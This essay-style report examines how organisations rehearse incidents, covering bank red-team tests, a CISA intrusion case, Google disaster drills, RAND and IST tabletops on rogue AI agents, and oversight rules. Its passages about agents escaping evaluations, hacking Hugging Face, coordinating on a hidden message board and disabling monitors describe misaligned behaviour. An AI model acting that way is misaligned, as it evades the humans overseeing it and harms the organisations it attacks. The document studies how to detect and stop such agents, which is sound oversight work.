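The defenders must not know about the test. The Commission reasons that security staff who knew would be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. The finding that radiologists missed more cancers in ordinary work than in a test session is good evidence for this concern.

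Once the active phase ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the defenders then write their own, listing the attack steps they detected and attaching the matching log entries. Within ten weeks of the end of testing, the two sides go through the whole attack together. They then hold a "purple teaming" session, where they discuss or try out attacks that the testers didn't get to. The two reports contain almost everything needed to calculate a hit rate and a time to notice for each step.

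The tests have no pass or fail result. The ECB calls them "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments", and the Dutch and German central banks write in *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?* that defenders should be allowed to make mistakes. The Commission also encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a test supervise the same firm during the test. Defenders who feared punishment would have a reason to leave what they missed out of their report.

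### The control team

During the test, only the control team, the firm's top management, the testers, the threat specialists and the authority know about it. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the control team as small as possible while giving it enough expertise and authority to make critical decisions. The team usually includes a senior executive. It needs contacts at the top of the incident-reporting chain, so that an alarm reaches someone who knows about the test before it reaches the police.

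The ECB's weekly estimates for each phase add up to roughly 410 to 950 hours of work for the team's leader and 250 to 530 for each other member.

The control team can halt the test at any time. Before it starts, the firm checks that it can restore the systems involved from backups. At least three testers take part, led by someone with five or more years' experience, and they log everything they do. Their contracts forbid them to destroy equipment, go beyond the agreed systems, or threaten or bribe staff. After the test, they remove whatever they installed.

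If the defenders notice the attack, the control team should let them respond as though it were real, and step in only if the response would harm the business or wrongly involve outsiders. The ECB gives the examples of defenders shutting down critical servers, notifying the supervisor or filing a police report. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents had attacked it, so defenders in a secret exercise at an AI company could easily do the same.

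A bank can't let its staff switch off payments to stop a simulated attack, so the control team may have to pause the exercise just as the defenders do the right thing. The team then learns that the defenders decided to stop the systems, but not whether doing so would have worked. AI companies can avoid this problem more easily by giving a decoy agent unimportant work and letting the overseers actually shut it down.

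The opposite problem arises when the defenders are too good and the testers get stuck. The control team can then give the testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, and record this. Otherwise, the exercise would not show how staff at a firm with a strong outer defence handle an intruder who gets past it. Exercises with AI agents need the same option. If an overseer refuses the agent's first bad command, the organisers should credit her with stopping it, then continue as though the command had gone through, to see how she handles the later stages of the incident.

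### Five months inside a federal agency

A published American case shows how badly detection can fail. In early 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began an unannounced test of a large civilian federal organisation. Its red team gained control of much of the network and then reached a partner organisation. CISA reports that after five months the defenders still did not appear to be investigating, so the red team told the security operations centre that it was there.

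Five months is a minimum detection time, because the red team ended the wait before the defenders noticed. The European tests have the same limit, since a 12-week test can't measure a detection time of 20 weeks.

Once the attackers had reached their main targets, they switched to a wider and often cruder range of methods to attract attention. A fault in one of their tools sent 8 gigabytes of data through the network in an afternoon, and the organisation's monitoring didn't flag it as unusual. An AI exercise could likewise start with subtle misbehaviour by the agent and make it cruder every hour. The organisers would then learn how blatant the misbehaviour must be before an overseer reacts, which is more informative than testing whether the overseer catches a single incident.

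Staff and security software had both detected parts of the intrusion. The software caught several of the red team's tools, but staff didn't always check its alerts daily. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour, but the security centre never heard about it. News of the message board at OpenAI also failed to spread. In both cases, a test that checked only whether anyone had noticed would have produced a reassuring result.

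CISA attributes much of the failure to the way the organisation worked:

- Technical staff sat in separate teams with different tools, and responsibility for some tools was split between groups.
- The security centre lacked the authority to change detection rules quickly.
- Defenders collected a lot of useless data while missing logs they needed, and kept many logs for only 60 to 90 days.
- They assumed that a parent body was monitoring one type of traffic, so they didn't watch it.
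- They had no procedure for taking affected servers offline for examination without disrupting operations.

More vigilant staff would have helped with the unread alerts but not with most of this list. An exercise report that scores only individuals would miss these causes.

The defenders had also grown used to catching their organisation's own red team, which relied on particular methods. CISA's testers used different methods and got past nearly all of the detection rules. Planted tests written by a company's own safety team carry the same risk, because overseers may learn to catch only the methods that team uses.

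The need for secrecy also conflicted with the need to fix a real weakness. The red team had entered through a server that lacked a security update, and it promptly told its contacts in the organisation. They took more than two weeks to install the update, and nobody investigated the affected servers thoroughly. CISA found that an unknown outsider had also exploited the flaw. A control team that learns of a real weakness has to get it fixed, even if the repair reveals the exercise. It also needs a complete log of staged activity so that it can distinguish real intruders from the red team.

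For the last three months, the red team worked openly with the defenders and held weekly discussions. CISA reports that the defenders responded faster to known methods and found activity they had previously missed. By then, though, they knew there was an intruder to find and had the red team's help. The case can't show how alert they were a year later.

### How often defenders notice

One case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate. CISA (2023) describes another test, at a large infrastructure organisation with mature security, where the red team again gained lasting access and moved between several sites. But the organisations in such advisories aren't a random sample, and authorities rarely publish results in a form that lets readers calculate a detection rate.

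The UK's version of these tests is called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 of them and lists poorly tuned monitoring among the weaknesses that made firms slower to detect an attack. The regulators counted 469 successful attack tactics, or about 36 per test. To calculate a detection rate, they would also have to count how many of the testers' actions the defenders saw.

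The same firms rated their ability to gather and use threat intelligence as higher than their targets. Detecting an intruder is a different skill, so both findings can be true. Still, a regulator who had only the self-assessments would have worried less.

Similar weaknesses turn up year after year. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) also found gaps in basic defences and told firms to work on detection and response. Carl Hunt of the consultancy Beyond Blue says in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* that many of the problems have persisted for years. Because the firms in each year's summary are probably mostly different, this suggests that firms learn little from reading about one another's failures, but it doesn't prove that testing is useless.

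### Disaster tests at Google

Software companies also rehearse accidental failures. At Google, site reliability engineers keep services running and take turns being on call. Google wants the number of these engineers to grow more slowly than the services they look after. Companies with thousands of AI agents have the same goal for their human overseers, so the way Google prepares its engineers is relevant to them.

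*Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability engineering, describes one method, role-play. A colleague prepares an imaginary outage and announces an alert. The engineer playing the person on call says what she would check or change, and the colleague tells her what she would see. Because she gets only the information she asks for, the exercise shows how she investigates and which wrong theories she clings to. It takes little time and doesn't require a replica of the system, but like any tabletop exercise, it can't test whether she would notice a problem on her own.

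Google also holds planned disaster tests, in which staff deliberately disable systems or pretend that an office is unreachable to see whether backups take over and whether the remaining people know what to do. When everyone has agreed to an interruption, staff can actually shut systems down, a step that the secret tests at banks have to cut short.

An AI company could announce that it will stop every agent on one cluster at 10 a.m. on Thursday, then measure how long the last copy takes to stop. OpenAI found its last running copy ten days after the July 19 alert. A planned shutdown might have revealed beforehand that OpenAI's list of running agents was incomplete. A company would still need an unannounced exercise to learn whether anyone would think to stop the agents.

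### What the scores depend on

Cyber exercises have a long history, but there are few controlled studies of whether their benefits last. A bank that does better in its second test, three years after its first, may have better-trained defenders, or it may have bought new software, hired new staff or faced weaker attackers.

The attackers' skill can greatly change the result. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps and the defenders have an independent 10% chance of noticing each one. The attackers then finish unseen about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If a more careful red team lowers the chance of detection to 2% per step, it finishes unseen about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰) against the same defenders. The European experience requirements keep out beginners, but red teams that meet them can still differ in skill. Leg-ups also make comparisons harder, because one red team may need three and another none.

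Reporting results for each step of an attack makes firms easier to compare, since two firms may have faced some of the same steps even if the full attacks differed. In AI exercises, organisers could also give every overseer the same staged misbehaviour, but the adversary would then be unable to adapt. A sensible programme would use fixed scenarios to compare overseers and a live red team to look for weaknesses that the scenarios missed.

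### Ranges that test models

Most of the recent AI work on cyber ranges tests models rather than people. Researchers put an agent in a replica network and record how far it gets. ExploitGym had the same purpose. The results help a company judge how much damage its agents could cause, but not whether its staff would catch them.

The two purposes are starting to overlap. The director of Locked Shields told SecurityWeek in 2025 that the organisers' research was bringing them closer to a "fully automated Blue Team". If human defenders work alongside such a system, the organisers will have to score people and software separately, as Anthropic did with its testers and classifier.

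Using an AI agent as the attacker causes a similar problem. Suppose a company uses its newest model to stage misbehaviour, and the share its overseers catch falls from 80% in spring to 60% in autumn. The overseers may have become careless, or the new model may be better at hiding. To tell which, the company can include in each round some recorded runs from the spring model that the overseers haven't seen before. If they still catch 80% of those, the drop is due to the new model. Recordings are good enough for this comparison because it only measures detection, and an agent doesn't need to respond until somebody has noticed it.

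## Tabletop exercises on AI incidents

A tabletop exercise needs little more than a room, an afternoon and a good scenario, while live tests and large cyber range exercises take months to prepare. Most of the AI incident exercises that governments, think tanks and companies have described publicly are tabletop exercises.

### How organisers build a tabletop

Public health agencies have long used tabletops to rehearse epidemics and chemical attacks, and most of what they have learned about design also applies to AI incidents. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies, mostly of tabletops. They advise organisers to choose one main aim first, because the other design choices depend on it, including who attends and how much the facilitator helps. For example, an AI company that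 wants to find out who can halt an evaluation at the weekend needs the on-call engineer and the research lead to attend. Most of the exercises reviewed nevertheless had several aims.

The organisers then write a scenario and divide it into injects, the events or pieces of information they give participants during the exercise. It helps to give each inject a time, a recipient and a decision it should force. Chambers and colleagues recommend narrow questions with a deadline, such as whether to close the schools at this point in the epidemic. An AI company could ask whether to stop a particular evaluation now, at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, on the evidence so far. A facilitator who asks how people would respond to a rogue agent will get general answers instead of a decision. Chambers and colleagues also recommend real names, a realistic time frame and some ambiguity in the early information.

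A facilitator delivers the injects and presses people who give vague answers, so she needs to know the subject well enough to recognise one. Observers write down who made each decision, what they knew at the time and where they disagreed. One study in the review recommended small groups of similar rank, because some people are afraid of making mistakes in front of others. Another found that dividing people by role left groups unable to answer some of the questions. An exercise about authority should probably mix the ranks, since an engineer who won't contradict a research director in an exercise is unlikely to do it during a real incident.

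Participants hold a "hot" debrief straight after the exercise and a "cold" one a few weeks later, when they have had time to think. The organisers then write an after-action report, which should give each problem a fix, an owner and a deadline. ASPR TRACIE's *Exercise Program Topic Collection* (2026), a US health department list of resources, includes a template from the emergency agency FEMA for tracking those fixes. Organisations neglect this follow-up. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) points out that health services keep identifying the same lessons from exercises and real emergencies, a sign that they often fail to act on them.

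### RAND's rogue-agent scenario

The most detailed public account of an AI tabletop exercise comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its "Day After AGI" exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator played the national security adviser.

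The exercise opens with intelligence and public reports of a huge cyberattack on the United States. Unknown attackers have hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. An expert briefs the participants and takes questions, and they discuss options that their imaginary staff have prepared. They have to decide whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

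In all four runs, the discussion depended on who was behind the attack. Participants considered an attack by China an act of war, which called for pre-empting Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres. They also wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines, but doubted that the government knew which these were or could switch them off.

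The second turn takes place a week later in the story. Participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate or reveal any motive. The facilitator asks what to do now, and how the first week's decisions look in hindsight. Every group wanted to attack the agents, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks it was counting on to coordinate the response. In two runs, people disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, because the civilians might also destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

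Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs a faster way to attribute attacks, sturdier infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and analysts made up 11 of the 12 participants in the third run. The results are therefore better evidence of what informed people would want in such a crisis than of what a real Principals Committee would do. RAND didn't score the participants, which is reasonable for an exercise meant to discover questions.

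The second turn may also be easier than a real crisis, because it gives participants the fact they most wanted. At Halden, crews did far worse when an indicator was wrong. A harder version of the RAND scenario could identify the wrong attacker in the second turn and correct the mistake in a third, after participants had acted on it. RAND plans an easier version, in which some future groups may be able to attribute the attack quickly, to see how much this helps.

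### What else has been rehearsed

The US cybersecurity agency CISA held the first joint government and industry tabletop on an AI security incident in June 2024. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). They included staff from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir. The exercise simulated a cyberattack involving an AI system. Participants had to work out what information to share with one another, whom to share it with, and how well their own response procedures would work as the incident developed.

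The main lesson CISA reported was that the exercise helped government officials and companies learn whom to call in each other's organisations. CISA then drafted a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents and tested it in a second tabletop with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI. CISA reports that about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA may do with the information. CISA's page about the series also provides scenarios that other organisations can use.

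Testing the draft in the second exercise made sense, because a procedure that looks clear to its writers may confuse the people who must follow it. However, a company can't share information about an agent's misbehaviour until somebody there notices it.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran an exercise at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington on April 8, 2025. Participants received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later updates added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed AGI. Participants played officials from bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, and had to judge whether the intelligence was reliable, how forcefully to respond, how to contain the system and what the law allowed.

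*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that the exercise showed current crisis responses may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI incidents. One participant, Peter Huang, said that no plan or manual existed for any of these events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. These are impressions from a single workshop, but the scenario, unlike RAND's opening, required participants to decide whether there was an incident at all. The roles IST names are in government, so participants were deciding how outsiders should react to a laboratory's problem. An engineer inside the laboratory would have had different evidence and could have stopped the system herself.

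Military planners have used tabletop exercises to decide what to buy. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US Army held its second AI tabletop with senior executives from companies including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, who advised it on where to invest in automated cyber defences.

AI companies also hold their own exercises, but they have published little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately rehearsing a public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. They were preparing for arguments over blame and for attempts by Congress to restrict AI. They spent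 much of the effort trying to educate members of Congress, in the hope of shaping the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of possible scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has published lessons from these sessions. Companies can reasonably prepare for public anger, but an exercise that begins the day after a catastrophe can't test whether staff would have prevented it. OpenAI's "range" may include exercises on detecting and stopping agents, and the company could clarify this by describing its scenarios.

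### Confidence and performance

People who attend tabletops usually say they benefited. After pandemic tabletops in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants who answered a survey agreed they were better prepared for a future health emergency, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. These self-reports don't show whether participants would perform better in a real emergency.

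In *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?*, Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 published studies of live and tabletop exercises, about three quarters of them American. Participants generally knew more about emergency procedures afterwards and felt more competent and confident. Organisations found gaps in their plans. But only a few studies followed participants into their later work or a real emergency, so the review could not establish whether the gains lasted or improved the response. Eight years later, Chambers and colleagues still described the effect of exercises on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research.

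Confidence can rise without any measurable gain in knowledge. *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* (Sena, Forde and colleagues, 2021) describes a one-hour tabletop, with short lectures before and after it, in which 18 trainee doctors had to sort and treat the victims of an imagined disaster at a sports arena. Their average confidence in handling such an event rose from 2 to 4 out of 5, but their average score on an eight-question knowledge test went from 63% to 64%. All the doctors who answered the final survey called the tabletop an effective teaching tool.

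That study was too small to rule out a real gain in knowledge. Twenty-two doctors answered the first survey and 13 the second, the questions changed in between, and the doctors had done a similar exercise before. They also divided up the jobs, so only one or two people in a group may have practised sorting patients. Even so, an organisation that relied on the confidence ratings would have concluded that the session was a great success. An AI company could avoid this mistake by giving its overseers a short simulator test before and after a tabletop, and by giving the same two tests to colleagues who did not take part.

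Two months before the Manchester Arena bombing of May 22, 2017, local health services rehearsed mass-casualty attacks in a one-day tabletop exercise and, a week later, in a one-day exercise that ran in real time. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain that year, 79 of them in Manchester. Only 38% of those who had attended the tabletop said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 86% of those who had attended the real-time exercise.

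The gap looks decisive until one separates the people who attended both.

| Manchester exercises attended | People | Said the tabletop helped | Said the real-time exercise helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop only | 5 | 2 | did not attend |
| Real-time exercise only | 20 | did not attend | 19 |
| Both | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Only eight people could compare the tabletop with the real-time exercise, and the difference was just two people. The tabletop was mainly for commanders, but most of the people surveyed had worked in operational roles, so some of the gap may reflect who attended rather than what they learned. The real-time exercise still did better in the survey, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

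Staff who had attended an exercise also felt better trained for the attack than those who hadn't. They rated their own performance that night about the same, averaging 4.06 compared with 3.94, a difference that could easily be chance. Several said in interviews that people who had practised helped those who hadn't, which may explain the similar ratings. The paper calls its findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, but that is too generous, because volunteers were judging themselves and nobody measured what they did. The interviews are more persuasive where they describe a particular choice. One responder had learned in an exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and said this changed which patients went to surgery that night.

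### Nobody has to notice anything

The main objection to using tabletops to test oversight is that they don't test whether staff would notice an incident. RAND's participants were told at the start about 26 deaths and a national emergency. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack until after somebody had notified the FBI, according to sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). A company's staff could respond well to every inject in an exercise and still fail to notice a real incident for a week.

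Organisers can reduce the problem, for example by opening with thirty ordinary-looking alerts, one of which is serious, and asking the engineers which they would investigate. IST's use of ambiguous intelligence was similar. This approach tests whether participants can interpret evidence, but they still know to look for trouble.

Actions also seem easier when people only talk about them. An engineer can say "we'd revoke its credentials" and the discussion moves on. A good facilitator asks who would do it, from which screen, and how they would know it had worked. She can also ask the engineer to open the list of running agents or call the out-of-hours number. If nobody answers, the team has found a problem that discussion alone would have missed.

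The sociologist Lee Clarke raised a deeper worry, that organisations may rehearse plans they have no good grounds for thinking will work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he examined plans for surviving nuclear war and cleaning up enormous oil spills at sea, where organisations had little or no experience of success to base their plans on. Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" and argued that they serve to persuade the public, regulators and sometimes the planners themselves that somebody has the danger under control. Planners often make them convincing by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one, as when they compared evacuating cities before a nuclear attack to evacuating them in peacetime.

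A plan for rogue AI agents could easily become a document of this kind, especially if its writers assume that an agent will behave like a human hacker whose account they can close. A tabletop exercise could then make matters worse, because executives who have talked through the plan will find it more believable. Research on exercises partly supports this concern. Carlström and colleagues note that people widely assume exercises make emergency services better prepared, even though a 2004 study by Perry found that exercises had rather limited effects on professional staff.

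But the published AI tabletops mostly had the opposite effect. RAND's participants concluded that the government lacked the means to respond, and Huang left IST's workshop saying that there was no plan. Clarke's argument applies better to a company that announces it has held an exercise but leaves out what went wrong. Organisers can guard against this by writing down beforehand what would count as a failure, such as two people each believing that the other can stop the agent. An exercise tests the plan only if the discussion could lead the organisers to reject it.

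### What a table is good for

Defenders of tabletops can grant all this and still argue that the exercises reveal confusion over authority and communication for very little money. RAND's four runs used about 100 hours of participants' time. The leader of the control team in a live test of a bank can alone expect to spend at least four times as long. This comparison leaves out the time RAND spent writing the scenario, but that time is spread over every run. An AI company could hold a two-hour tabletop every month and still spend far less than on a single live test.

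The problems that tabletops reveal are also common. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, a summary of lessons from such exercises, lists unclear leadership and weak communication about risk among the usual findings. A company can discover both without building a replica of its systems. If the facilitator asks who can restart an evaluation and the research lead and the security lead give different answers, the company has found an important gap in leadership early in the exercise.

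Tabletops are less reliable at finding practical faults. Participants in exercises across Asia, the Middle East and Africa rated them lowest for identifying key gaps, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues cite earlier work in which exercises under realistic pressure exposed errors that discussions had missed. English hospitals must therefore hold a tabletop every year, a communications test every six months and a major live exercise every three years. It makes sense for an AI company to use a tabletop to settle who may stop an agent, then use a simulator or live drill to find out whether that person can do it.

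The benefit of an exercise depends on how quickly someone fixes the problems it reveals. After the Manchester exercises, one responder's team fixed a few basic problems. On the night of the bombing, less than two months later, the team could concentrate on getting blood to patients.

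## What laws, official guidance and company policies require

Rules on human oversight can require someone to keep watch, to be trained, or to show in a test that they can catch and stop a failure. US nuclear rules require tests of reactor operators, and EU financial law requires live attack tests of large banks. The EU's AI Act requires trained overseers for some uses of AI but does not require them to be tested. The clearest official call to rehearse incidents with AI agents comes from voluntary US guidance.

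### The US guidance of October 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). In October, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is now the US government's preferred term for AI, not a reference to a hypothetical machine cleverer than everyone. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they think some may suit companies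 that deploy such agents.

Several items bear directly on overseers.

| Item | What the agencies advise | What a company still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Give agents instructions that state the task's scope and limits | Whether the on-call staff see those instructions too |
| 1.6 | Write a policy of intended responses to defined scenarios, and build automated enforcement | Which responses need a person |
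| 1.7 | Build ways to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly | How fast is fast enough |
| 1.9 | Test and red-team control measures before deploying them | Whether a person answering alarms counts as a control measure |
| 2.1 | Set indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses | Who assigns the score at 3 a.m. |
| 2.2 | Run drills and simulations of incidents | How often, with how much warning, and what counts as passing |

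Item 2.2 covers detection, response, recovery and reporting in a single sentence. A company that reads it literally needs more than a tabletop exercise, which can't test detection. Under a looser reading, a company could hold one discussion a year and still say that it follows the guidance.

The fourth practice is to validate and secure monitors. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during testing, because there is too much data for researchers to read. If Painter is right, this practice matters a great deal. Most human overseers at these companies would be responding to alarms, so exercises there should mostly simulate alarms.

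Item 1.9 of the guidance advises companies to use both people and AI systems to test their controls, and to use AI systems for this only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. The same limit makes sense for any exercise in which a live model plays the misbehaving agent. Johnson quotes this sentence and takes the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor AI, but the sentence is only about testing controls.

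Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to have policies on when to take a model or test offline. They also want executives, once briefed on the risks, to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This is good advice for restarts. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7 while the leaders handling the server failure didn't know about the agents' message board. But involving executives could delay a pause. The July 19 alert came early on a Sunday morning, and an engineer who had to find and brief an executive before acting would have lost still more time. A company can avoid this delay by letting the engineer pause alone and involving executives in the restart.

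### What counts as a control incident

The guidance defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the task's limits or ensure human oversight. An event can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

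An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore don't treat hijacking, in which an outsider controls an agent through instructions hidden in a web page, for example, as the primary cause of a control incident. They make this distinction because NIST already has a definition and guidelines for cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target and not the source. But an engineer who sees an agent copying passwords can't tell whether an attacker directed it, and she should stop it either way. A drill programme built strictly around the definition would leave out hijacking, one of the four causes of misbehaviour on Anthropic's list.

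The definition also depends on how well the operator wrote the instructions. Item 1.3 is therefore useful to people as well as agents, because it gives the on-call engineer a text to check the agent's actions against. The ExploitGym responders may have lacked such a text.

In its press release announcing the guidance, the NSA (2026) described control incidents differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". An agent that disables its monitor inside a sealed test environment clearly meets the guidance's definition but arguably not the press release's. Two teams using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same drill involved a reportable incident. The NSA also addressed a wider audience, strongly encouraging every organisation that uses these systems to adopt the practices.

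Earlier in 2026, CISA and the NSA joined the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies in publishing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes it as advice on developing and deploying agents securely. A summary on longform.social lists regular testing of incident response plans among the guidance's recommendations. Testing can reveal a wrong phone number or a missing backup, but a plan can pass even if the person who has to start it would miss the alert.

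NIST may publish more detailed advice. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists areas for future work, including updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. NIST is also considering new resources to help model developers prepare.

### Trained overseers under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. OpenClaw's failure to obey Summer Yue would not meet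 the "safe state" requirement, and a stop that left deletions waiting in a queue might not either.

Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Bahner and colleagues found that experiencing missed alarms did more to make people check than a warning did, although a provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough to meet this requirement.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The competence requirement is the closest the two articles come to requiring proof of performance, but neither sets a test, a pass mark or an interval for retesting. Results from 200 planted tests would give a regulator much better evidence of competence than certificates from a half-day course.

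The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watch list. Two competent and trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%, but the figure could stay close to 20% if they are looking at the same misleading photograph. Finding out how much the second person helps therefore requires a test.

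The EU first set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, then moved to postpone it. The later dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, neither article applies yet.

Even then, many of these agents will fall outside both articles. A coding agent that manages a company's own computing cluster isn't normally a high-risk system. The Act also exempts most research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so it probably wouldn't have covered the evaluation that OpenAI's agents escaped from.

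### Duties that begin when somebody notices

Other EU rules apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how the models are used. These developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, keep their models secure and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter lists loss of control among the risks to assess and red-teaming among the security measures. Red-teaming could show whether staff react to an intruder, much as the tests of banks do. But a company can meet the Code's main commitments, which cover risk assessments, safeguards, responsibilities and reports, without staging an incident to see whether its overseers catch it.

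California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 therefore covers some of the internal work that the EU's high-risk rules leave out, but it doesn't require companies to rehearse the responses they describe.

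SB 53 could still indirectly make drills mandatory, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for not following its own framework. A company whose framework promised two unannounced drills a year would have to hold them. The penalty also gives companies a reason to make vaguer commitments, such as to "maintain readiness".

Both sets of rules set reporting deadlines that run from when the company learns of the incident. Under the Code, signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it. In California, developers generally have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, and OpenAI made the connection on July 20. Under a five-day limit starting on July 20, OpenAI could have reported two weeks after the break-in and still been on time.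 Because a company that never notices an incident never misses the deadline, reporting rules alone give companies little reason to get better at noticing. Regulators could partly address this by asking companies how much time passed between the first alert and discovery.

### Company promises to hold drills

OpenAI's 2023 draft of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous, was more explicit than any of these laws. It called for safety drills at least once a year to give the organisation "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. OpenAI wanted the drills to include the pressures of its business and culture. An engineer who tried to halt a valuable evaluation on a Saturday would face such pressures. The revised framework of April 2025 seems to have dropped the yearly requirement.

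A yearly drill would be useful for exposing faults, but it would show little about how reliably people respond. Three clean drills, one a year from 2024 to 2026, would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%, by the formula given earlier.

It is also unclear who would now run such drills at OpenAI. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, August 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI. The report doesn't show that drills stopped, and another team may have taken over the work.

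In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised to have emergency procedures and to run exercises to make sure it was ready to use them. The procedures were for pausing training when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, responding to a security incident involving a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and dealing with severe jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The policy didn't list procedures for an overeager agent wrecking a cluster. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports, so the 2024 wording is poor evidence of what it promises today.

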